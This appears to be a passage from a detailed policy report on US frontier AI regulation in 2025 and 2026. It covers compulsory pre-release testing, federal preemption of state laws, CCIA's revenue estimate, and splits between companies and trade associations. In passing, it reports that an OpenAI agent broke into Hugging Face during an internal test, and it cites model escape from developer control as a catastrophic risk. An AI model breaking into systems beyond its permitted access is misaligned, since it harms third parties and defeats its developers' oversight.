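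Many harms can be remedied afterwards. A supermarket whose hiring tool unfairly rejected women, for example, can interview them and pay them compensation. Courts cannot compensate people killed by a biological weapon. Hacking is in between, because an engineer can repair a damaged network but nobody can make a stolen medical record secret again. BSA's focus on weapons and advanced cyberattacks makes sense because punishment afterwards works worst in these cases.

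The case for a compulsory wait is much stronger when a developer publishes its model's weights, because it cannot get them back. If Larch instead runs the model on its own computers, it can withdraw the model within hours, and a power to suspend it after release would prevent much of the harm without delaying the launch. Romney's bill and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill treat the two kinds of release alike.

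Officials will sometimes block safe models. Suppose they review 200 models, 10 of them dangerous, and their test catches 9 of the dangerous ones but also wrongly flags 19 of the 190 safe ones. More than two-thirds of the blocked models would be safe. If each wrongly blocked model costs the public $2 billion in lost benefits, the total cost is $38 billion. If each dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, blocking nine of them saves an average of $45 billion, so the power to block is just worth having. If the chance is 0.5%, blocking them saves only $22.5 billion, and the power is not worth having. These figures are invented and nobody knows the real ones, which is a strong reason to start with compulsory testing and a narrow blocking power.

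The mistakes could also lead to deaths. A model that finds flaws in hospital software protects patients only if hospitals can use it, so a 90-day ban may leave patients exposed. The June 2026 order's early access for trusted partners would help, but Romney's bill defines release as giving anyone outside the company access, so a ban would seem to apply to those partners too.

On September 16, 2026, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders to ask for mandatory standards set by government and mandatory independent audits. They cited the summer's incidents as a reason to examine models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Two years earlier, ARI had worked with ITI to seek a permanent testing institute.

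The word "internally" matters because OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July during one of the company's own tests, which a ban on public release would not have prevented. Neither Romney's bill nor Hawley and Blumenthal's restricts what a developer does with a model inside the company. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would, though, require a developer to cooperate with the Energy Department from the start of training, so officials could ask about a model months before its release.

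## Preemption of state laws as the condition for federal rules

BSA, CCIA, NetChoice, TechNet and the US Chamber have all asked for national AI rules instead of different rules in each state. Congress can do this by preempting state laws, with or without imposing new federal duties on developers. In 2025 it considered preemption without new duties, while the two House texts of 2026 combined preemption with mandatory audits.

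### The ten-year moratorium

A clause in the 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the clause covered laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but not laws that facilitated AI. It would therefore have applied to rules on hiring software as well as to audits of frontier developers, and Congress would not have replaced them with federal rules.

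The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and its allies told Senate leaders on June 9 that they "strongly support" the moratorium. Most of the signatories were state and local chambers, and the few other national groups included the Meat Institute and a petroleum association. BSA, CCIA, ITI, NetChoice and TechNet did not sign, but a letter from general business groups is poor evidence of what technology associations thought. CCIA backed the moratorium separately. In *Learning from Internet Tax Freedom* (2025), CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, compared the moratorium with a 1998 law that stopped states from taxing internet access.

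The signatories argued that a moratorium would give Congress time to adopt tailored rules "as necessary", which left open the possibility that Congress would adopt none. They also wrote that one state's laws affect people in other states, because companies build a single national product that complies with those laws. It is reasonable to object to California or New York setting policy for Alabama, but this argument weakens the claim that companies face a costly patchwork, since a company that builds one product to the strictest standard does not need fifty versions.

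Wagener's comparison with internet taxes has a similar weakness. Congress can ban a tax on internet access without needing a replacement to protect users, but if it bans a safety audit without replacing it, nobody may look for the danger the audit was meant to find.

Senator Ted Cruz's version of the moratorium omitted the House's exemption for criminal laws, according to the Center for American Progress (2025). After the Senate's parliamentarian raised concerns, Cruz tied the ban more closely to federal broadband grants. The centre argued that the revised text was still a blanket ban, and that it probably put a $42.5 billion grant programme at stake, not just the $500 million the bill would add. Negotiators then tried a five-year version, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Some senators who had wanted a moratorium must have voted to remove this one, so opposition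 was weaker than the margin suggests.

### From the October comments to the March framework

In October 2025 three of the associations raised the demand for preemption with the White House science office, which had asked for comments on rules that hindered AI. TechNet wanted a moratorium only on state laws about developing frontier models, until the country had a federal framework and national standards. It would have left states some room to regulate high-risk consumer uses. It asked the administration to harmonise standards for testing and evaluation but did not say whether testing should be mandatory.

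Richards, on behalf of the Chamber, strongly favoured a federal strategy that preempted state laws, except in insurance, which states have long regulated. He cited an estimate that Colorado's AI law would cost the state up to 40,000 jobs. He also objected to the law's requirements, arguing that people who accuse an AI model of discrimination should have to show intent, not just unequal results. The Chamber would presumably oppose Colorado's standard even in a uniform federal law.

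Hedger (2025), writing for NetChoice, wanted a "light-touch national framework." He suggested that the administration revise NIST's framework as a stopgap if Congress did not pass a moratorium. Some state laws refer to NIST's framework, so revising it could make those laws more consistent without going through Congress. He did not offer a federal testing requirement in return for preemption.

President Trump declared in November that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). S&P Global (2025) listed the Chamber among supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws through the annual defence bill or an executive order, and CCIA urged Congress to use the defence bill. On December 11 Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous"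 laws from some federal broadband money. An earlier draft of the order criticised Colorado's law and California's transparency law for frontier developers, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can make states more cautious. The Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for naming the onerous laws, but MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the threat to broadband money still influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back. Because Trump had already repealed Biden's reporting duty, developers would have had no comparable federal duty if the task force had defeated California's law in court.

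In a legislative framework published on March 20, 2026, the White House called on Congress to stop states from regulating AI development or penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States could still enforce general child-protection laws. The Chamber praised the framework. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said it underscored the urgency of American leadership, but added that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). We found no statements by BSA, ITI, NetChoice or TechNet on the signed order or the March framework, though they may have made some.

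### Three versions of the House clause

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have stopped states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have applied general laws and regulated what happens after a model's release. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) noted that "development" covered training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model was safe enough to release.

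He expected courts to look at what a state law does, not just how it is worded. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states do. Courts might likewise strike down a state law on chatbots for children if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly also override parts of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. Trahan's office said the draft would also have overridden a California law on disclosing training data, the Washington Examiner reported.

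The July clause, section 9(b) in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers only disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. It expressly leaves states free to protect children, regulate companies that use AI and decide what their own agencies buy. A state could still regulate a supermarket's hiring tool, so the clause does little to limit the kind of law Richards complained about most. Colorado has since replaced that law with a less onerous one, according to Bullock, without help from Congress.

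The July clause is stronger than the June one in one respect, because it has no time limit. It is also hard to interpret, because it bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers but the bill does not define "new". New obligations could be those that a state adopts after the federal law, or those that go beyond the federal law's requirements. Policy Gradients describes the bill as taking precedence over "new state laws", which fits the first reading. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says in its summary that the clause is aimed at frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, which fits the second.

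On November 19 Trahan announced a change to floor preemption, under which more protective state laws would survive. By November 29 she had not published the full text, so it was unclear who would decide whether a state law was more protective, and whether they would compare whole laws or individual duties.

Illinois's law shows how much these differences matter. DLA Piper notes that it is the only one of the three state frontier laws to require third-party audits. The governor signed it in July 2026 and the yearly audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Illinois defines a large developer much as the June draft does, which set the threshold at $500 million in revenue for the previous year.

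Suppose a company called Willow has trained a frontier model, earned $700 million last year, and spent $800 million on AI over the past three years. Illinois would require Willow to hire an auditor, but the July bill would not, because the company has spent less than $1 billion on AI.

| Version | Could Illinois require its audit? | Would federal law require one? |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Not for ten years | No |
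| June 2026 draft | Probably not for three years | Yes, twice a year |
| July 2026 bill | Depends on the meaning of "new" | No |
| November 2026 change | Yes, if it counts as more protective | No, if the thresholds stay the same |

On the second reading of "new", nobody could make Willow hire an auditor under the July bill. This gap exists because section 9(b) shields every company that builds an AI model, while the federal audits apply only to companies above the bill's revenue and spending thresholds. The sponsors could close the gap by limiting preemption to companies with a matching federal duty. A federal floor would close it too, but could also let states go much further. To prevent catastrophes, a state might require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The July clause would block that requirement, but under a floor the state could argue that its licensing system was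 more protective and should survive.

### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), Wagener estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $39 billion on contracts and add $561 billion in tax revenue between 2026 and 2035.

For the contracts, he assumed that the government would spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade, that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive, and that uniform rules would increase AI adoption by 20%:

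0.15 × 0.20 × $1.3 trillion = $39 billion.

The 15% comes from CCIA's own research, but Wagener gave no source for the 20%. The estimate also assumes that contractors would pass all their savings on to the government. These assumptions are debatable, but they affect less than 7% of the total.

For the tax revenue, he started from a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group, that AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. He applied this to a projected GDP of $43.9 trillion and assumed that the government would collect 17.3% of the extra output:

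0.015 × $43.9 trillion × 0.173 = $114 billion in 2035.

With smaller gains in earlier years, starting at $8 billion in 2026, the total comes to $561 billion.

The 1.5% is a forecast of what AI will add to the economy, as Knowledge at Wharton explains, but Wagener credits the entire gain to preemption. Nearly all of his result therefore depends on an assumption that does not appear in the arithmetic: that AI would add nothing to GDP by 2035 without preemption. Wagener himself did not go that far. He wrote that without preemption "most" of the domestic benefits would come later or fall outside the ten-year window.

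The added revenue from preemption falls to about $281 billion if state laws would eliminate half of AI's contribution to growth, and to $56 billion if they would eliminate a tenth. CCIA did not estimate how much of that contribution state laws would eliminate. It counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, but these counts do not measure how much the laws slow anyone down.

Official forecasts also make the assumption hard to defend. The Congressional Budget Office expects AI to raise productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*. That would make productivity about 1% higher after ten years. The office's forecasts generally assume that current law stays in place, so it expects this substantial gain without preemption.

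The fixed 17.3% share matters less, since at 15% the added revenue would still be $486 billion. But the share may change if AI shifts income from wages to profits, which the government taxes differently. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports on a Yale model in which a slow AI boost to growth barely changes federal revenue in 2030. CCIA expects an extra $47 billion that year. With rapid growth, the Yale model shows a gain of $216 billion. The real figure could therefore be higher or lower than CCIA's, but these are again estimates of what AI would do with or without preemption.

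Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had estimated the benefit at up to $269 billion. His later estimate is more than twice as large, even though he assumed a smaller boost to growth, about 0.15 percentage points a year instead of 0.4. The main reason is that in May he counted a flat $120 billion of extra output each year, while in November he let the gains accumulate from year to year. Neither estimate measures the effect of any particular state law.

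Wagener's figure is also an estimate of the benefits of overriding all state laws that single out AI. The July House clause would leave most of those laws in place, so even if his figure were reliable, it would not measure the value of that bill.

### The case against preemption

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption in the June draft a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). He argued that state lawmakers had protected families from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to change course. On the right, Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter".

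Bullock's objection carries more weight because he wanted the federal rules. He expected models to become more dangerous between 2027 and 2029, and states to respond with laws that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. The June draft would have blocked those laws, and because Congress passes AI laws much less easily than states do, the country might have been left with the 2026 rules for years. He would have accepted Congress overriding state laws on transparency, incident reports and audits of catastrophic risks if it also set up strong federal rules on the same subjects. The July clause came much closer to this, though Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* still listed preemption among its concerns.

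Bullock also made one of the best arguments for national rules. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", but its law gives officials no explicit power to write detailed standards. AI companies choose and pay the auditors, who may compete for their business by being lenient. The Commerce Department could license the auditors, as both House texts propose, and has far more experience of running complex programmes. This is a good reason for Congress to create federal audits, but it does not justify blocking the Illinois law before those audits exist.

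The patchwork complaint is weaker for frontier laws than for AI laws in general. The California, New York and Illinois laws have similar requirements, and much of the House draft is based on them. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. A developer can meet all these deadlines by reporting within 24 hours in such emergencies and within 72 hours otherwise. TechNet has a stronger case on automated decisions, where it says states use conflicting definitions, but the July clause would not preempt most state laws on that subject.

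Without preemption, the associations have to fight state bills one at a time. CCIA opposed a broad Connecticut AI bill at a hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor in May to veto it, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. BSA, CCIA and NetChoice had also objected to preventive regulation itself in their 2025 letter on New York's RAISE Act.

### Was preemption offered in exchange for testing?

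In 2025 the associations mostly sought preemption without offering to accept testing duties in return. In its letter, the Chamber supported giving Congress ten years to decide whether any rules were necessary. NetChoice wanted light federal rules, and CCIA assumed no new federal duties in its estimate. TechNet came closest to proposing an exchange, because its moratorium would have ended once federal standards were in place. But the moratorium would have begun before those standards existed, and TechNet did not propose a deadline for Congress to set them.

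If Congress had blocked state laws before agreeing on federal rules, a developer that disliked audits would have benefited from every year without an agreement. A moratorium on state laws that expired after two years would have given developers a reason to help pass a federal law before then.

Obernolte and Trahan proposed preempting state laws in exchange for audits and reporting rules. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and, according to Bullock, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan accepted it in return for those requirements. NetChoice welcomed the national standard in their draft but asked them to change the audits, which would have kept preemption while reducing what companies had to accept in return. In its July letter, BSA went further than the other associations on preventive rules, but it did not agree to compulsory audits.

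Floor preemption makes the exchange much less attractive to the associations. Developers would take on federal audits and still have to obey stricter state laws. They would escape only the weaker state laws, which burden them least. Preemption without federal duties also looks less likely now that Democrats are about to take control of the House. Before a December 1 panel on preemption where Schruers was due to speak, Broadband Breakfast listed three questions to watch: whether CCIA would accept a floor, what the industry would trade for preemption, and whether the $600 billion estimate could persuade a Democratic House majority.

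## Where member companies disagreed with each other and with their associations

On September 12, 2023, Microsoft went further than two of its own associations in supporting AI licensing. Its president, Brad Smith, supported licensing outright at a Senate Judiciary hearing, according to the committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023). At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing the same afternoon, BSA and ITI testified without mentioning licensing in their written statements. Microsoft was a BSA member and paid dues to ITI that fiscal year.

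### Licensing in 2023

In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) said Microsoft supported the licensing regime Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed, though he thought many important details still had to be worked out. He was blunter in person, and Quartz reports that he called licensing "indispensable" in high-risk cases. He compared it to a driving licence, because a company could not offer its model until it had passed through "that gate".

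Smith also wanted licences for data centres. AI that controlled critical systems, such as the power grid, would run only in licensed facilities, and developers of highly capable models would have to use licensed cloud providers. Microsoft is a large cloud provider, so the law would have required other companies to buy a service that Microsoft sells. The proposal had a sound purpose, since a thief who copies a model from a badly protected data centre can ignore the developer's safeguards. But it would be very hard to apply to open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them, and their publishers could not ensure that every copy stayed in a licensed data centre.

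IBM, another BSA member, took the opposite view. In May 2023 its privacy chief, Christina Montgomery, was due to ask senators for rules on specific uses, "not regulating the technology itself", according to the Washington Examiner's *IBM executive to ask Congress for ‘precision regulation’ of artificial intelligence*. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote that a licensing regime risked regulatory capture, in which large companies bend the rules to suit themselves, and would raise costs for open-source developers. He pointed out that the government had never licensed the invention of new computer chips, only regulated how people used them. The comparison is weak for frontier models, because a model may be able to help with a weapon as soon as its training ends, whereas a chip needs software before it can do anything dangerous.

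The disagreement became public on December 5, 2023, when IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group that favours open models and includes Dell, AMD and Intel. In a policy post dated the same day, IBM called proposals such as licensing "not helpful" (quoted in Futurum Group's *The Push for Open Systems*). IBM's head of government affairs accused Microsoft of raising fears about open-source competitors, as he said it had done for decades (quoted in O'Brien (2023), *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*).

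Meta's view of licensing is less certain. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, accused OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and feared a ban on open-source research. Strict licensing could amount to such a ban, but LeCun does not mention licences in his remarks in O'Brien's article, and his social media posts are not company policy.

OpenAI was clearly in favour of mandatory federal review. Bradley's *U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Historic Hearing on AI Regulation* (2023) describes Altman asking for a new federal agency to license models. BSA listed OpenAI as a member in July 2026, but that does not establish whether it was a member when Altman testified in May 2023. His testimony therefore shows that developers disagreed with each other, but not that OpenAI broke with BSA.

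### Anthropic and the state laws

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 shortly before the governor signed it in September 2025. The law requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Technology industry lobbying had already weakened it, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). A month after the signing, TechNet asked the White House for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models, which would presumably have covered SB 53. TechNet has announced Anthropic as a new member, but the announcement does not show whether Anthropic had joined by then. If it had, TechNet was asking the government to suspend a law that one of its own members had just endorsed.

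The letter that BSA, CCIA and NetChoice signed against New York's RAISE Act is not evidence of a similar break between Anthropic and an association it belonged to. Anthropic was not on BSA's 2026 member list, and it is unclear whether it belonged to CCIA or NetChoice.

In September 2026 Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a proposal in the Massachusetts Senate. According to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, the proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Under the FRONTIER Act, independent verification organizations would do much the same work at least every six months. All three companies belong to ITI, so ITI would have trouble writing a letter on compulsory evaluators that satisfied them all.

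### Company views on government review in 2026

IBM CEO Arvind Krishna accepted some government review of models in May 2026, when officials were discussing what became the June order. In Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, he said that review would serve everybody well if officials reached a judgment "within a few days or a few weeks", but that a "bloated bureaucracy" would not. The final order's 30 days are close to his limit, and the draft's 90 days are well beyond it. His answer fits BSA's praise for the order's voluntary approach, but he did not say whether he would accept compulsory review if it were equally quick.

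After the government restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June, some executives at frontier companies called Trump's case-by-case approach more damaging than anything Biden had proposed, according to a Politico report cited in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). The industry had donated heavily to Trump's campaign in the hope of being left alone, but now wanted a formal framework.

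The executives spoke anonymously, so nobody can match their views with a particular association's letters. A framework could mean a published 14-day voluntary review or a licensing law with a fixed deadline, and either would give companies the certainty they asked for. The reports are good evidence that executives disliked unpredictable government, but much weaker evidence that they wanted mandatory testing.

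In PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association openly described a "real need for a formal process" and wanted to avoid one-off licences. Other industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House in case it responded with export controls. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, said the Trump administration had brought about "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". Khan had worked for the administration whose rules Trump scrapped, but the evidence that companies feared retaliation does not depend on his account.

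By September company leaders were asking for rules more openly. On September 15 PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry's warnings about AI were having no effect in Washington. Trump had said the day before that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. Two weeks later Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the companies that signed his voluntary accord.

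### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had meanwhile written its own bill, and Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a developer and its frontier models. The developer could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

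The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. On that description, the government could not block a model for helping someone make nerve gas, although the FRONTIER Act covers chemical weapons.

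Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act and found it weaker in several ways. Evaluators would certify themselves instead of earning a federal licence, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or decide what counts as a safe model. Bullock worried that these evaluators, like Illinois's auditors, would compete by being lenient. The draft would also override state frontier laws and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. But Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act's treatment of security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research.

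The two bills differ most on who acts first in an emergency. Suppose an evaluator finishes assessing a model made by Rowan, the imaginary company, on March 1 and finds an imminent risk of a $2 billion cyberattack. Both bills would require the evaluator to tell the Commerce Department by March 4. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the model that day for up to 45 days if the danger was too urgent to wait. Anthropic's draft would instead require the department to build its own case and petition a federal court. If preparing the case took a week and the judge needed three more weeks, Rowan could keep selling the model until April 1.

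The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, but it would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would probably consider that harm anyway, because the department could not win without proving it, so the delay is a more serious problem than this omission.

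After the June export controls, Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved. Hashim thought the draft plainly came from a company trying to protect itself from a capricious government. But a quick hearing after an emergency order would give developers much of the same protection.

Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft reflected a policy framework the company had been promoting since June. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said Anthropic had shared the draft with a few congressional offices and that the draft left out some of what the company ultimately wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company circulating a bill is telling Congress what it is asking for. That is a fair point, because a congressional office could use the draft as evidence that even the most safety-minded developer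 would accept weaker rules. After the backlash, Anthropic promised to revise the preemption clause, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Amodei went further on December 7. In a post translated in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), he admitted that Anthropic should not have presented the text as what looked like a complete bill and that its preemption clause was too broad. He promised that Anthropic would support internal risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, and evaluators with employee-like access. He also wanted waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI, and a brake on development when safety required it. He wrote that federal law should mainly set a floor for the states, which puts him at odds with BSA and TechNet.

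Amodei defended Anthropic's record on SB 53 and on SB 1047, an earlier California bill, as an attempt to get the strictest rules that could realistically pass. Both opponents of regulation and some safety advocates had criticised that approach. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for his proposals, with little support from other companies or in Washington.

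### What each kind of company gains and loses

The companies disagree partly on principle and partly because they earn money in different ways. The table shows how three common rules would affect them.

| Kind of company | High compute threshold | Compulsory outside audit | Licence before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has duties that smaller rivals escape | Pays for it and reveals secrets, but can show customers the result | Risks delay, but faces fewer new competitors |
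| Software firm that buys or adapts models | Escapes, unless adapting a model counts as training it | Learns more about a supplier's model, and may pay more for it | Waits longer for new models |
| Cloud or chip supplier | May lose sales if developers train smaller models to avoid the rules | Little effect, unless auditors inspect data centres | Sells less if training slows, but a licensed cloud may gain customers |
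| Publisher of open-weight models | Escapes if its models are small | Cannot repair copies already downloaded | May never qualify, because users can remove safeguards |
| Business outside technology | Escapes | Gets some assurance, and may pay part of the cost | Waits for useful tools, but has longer to repair its own systems |

A frontier developer's view of a licence depends partly on its lead over competitors. A company six months ahead loses sales during a 90-day review, while one with many competitors close behind might accept the same delay if the licence kept some of them out. Krishna and LeCun suspected the leading developers of wanting this protection from competition. The suspicion is reasonable, but a developer that feared its own technology would ask for the same law.

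Most of BSA's members buy or adapt models, and its July 2026 letter suits them well. The high compute threshold and capabilities test that BSA wanted would keep most of these members outside any frontier rule. The test would also help OpenAI and Microsoft by exempting large models that pose no serious national security risk. The letter favors security companies too, since BSA argues that language models will never be a complete cybersecurity solution and that customers also need the network and device protection that members such as Cisco and Palo Alto Networks sell.

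IBM's preference for regulating uses of AI also suits its business. In the article where he rejected licensing, Krishna promoted watsonx, an IBM platform that helps companies keep track of how they train and monitor their models. A law requiring companies to document high-risk uses would give them a reason to buy it.

A compute threshold could reduce chip makers' sales if developers stop just below it. A developer planning a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations could avoid a rule for models above 10^26 by cutting the run by a sixth, and it would then buy less computing power. Open models offer chip makers another source of customers, because every company that runs its own copy needs hardware. That may help explain why AMD and Intel joined the AI Alliance, though both also have reasons to value open research.

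An audit after release helps publishers of open weights least, because they can act on its findings only in their next model. To be useful for them, an audit would have to come before publication, which would make it feel much more like a licence.

The Chamber's members outside technology have mixed interests. A bank wants to use the latest model to detect fraud, and it wants the model before criminals get it. Early access for trusted partners, as in the June order, would give a large bank both. A small restaurant is unlikely to be a trusted partner, so it would mostly notice the wait and any increase in price.

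### Do associations follow a veto or provide cover?

Associations may take only positions that no large member opposes. That would explain BSA's silence on licensing, since a letter for or against it would anger Microsoft or IBM. Members may instead use associations to hide their opposition, endorsing a rule in public while paying a lobby group to fight it.

A member's silence is consistent with either explanation. The best test would be a case where a large member publicly supports a specific rule that its association actively opposes. The association's internal records could then show whether the member argued against the association's letter, abstained or helped write it, but such records rarely become public. Federal lobbying reports list the bills an association worked on but do not have to state which side it took or which members asked for that position.

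An association that needs many members' consent would often be more cautious than its most eager member, and this veto explanation fits BSA in 2023 well. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, dated June 5, Montgomery (2023) asked for impact assessments of high-risk systems. Smith wanted more oversight of AI that makes important decisions about vulnerable people. Three months after Montgomery's answers, BSA asked Congress for impact assessments, which suited both companies, and left out licensing, on which they disagreed. When the Thune–Klobuchar bill appeared that November, IBM supported it, while BSA promised only to work with the sponsors.

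ITI's silence on the House bills is also consistent with the dispute among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in Massachusetts. The silence is weaker evidence, because ITI may have commented privately or prioritized other bills.

TechNet's request for a moratorium is harder to explain. If Anthropic was a member in October 2025, it either had no veto or chose not to use one. Anthropic also doesn't seem to have been using the association as cover, since it had publicly supported SB 53 and there is no sign that it asked TechNet to undermine the law.

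Amazon, Google and Meta signed the October 2024 letter asking Congress to make the AI Safety Institute permanent in their own names, but NetChoice and CCIA did not sign. This fits neither explanation well. If associations adopt whatever no large member opposes, NetChoice and CCIA might have signed too. If the companies had wanted the associations to oppose the institute on their behalf, one of the two might have attacked it, but we found no statement by either against making it permanent. Smaller members may have objected. NetChoice also strongly favors limited government, and its staff may defend that position without instruction from Google.

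Anthropic's draft bill shows that a company can ask for weaker rules in private without an association's help. Anthropic said the draft reflected proposals it had already published, so the gap between its public and private positions may have been smaller than critics thought. Lekas's comments in June suggest a different use for associations, which is to say in public what members afraid to criticise the White House will say only anonymously. Both explanations depend on companies' public statements being at least as friendly to regulation as their private ones, but in June their public statements may have been less friendly.

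In June 2026, NetChoice criticised the draft House bill's "aggressive auditing regime". Three months later Google and Meta, both members according to their 2025 lists, accepted outside audits and said it might make sense to write them into law. The companies may have changed their minds after NetChoice spoke. A better test could come soon if NetChoice opposes a similar federal audit requirement while they are still members. Reporters could then ask Google and Meta whether NetChoice is speaking for them.
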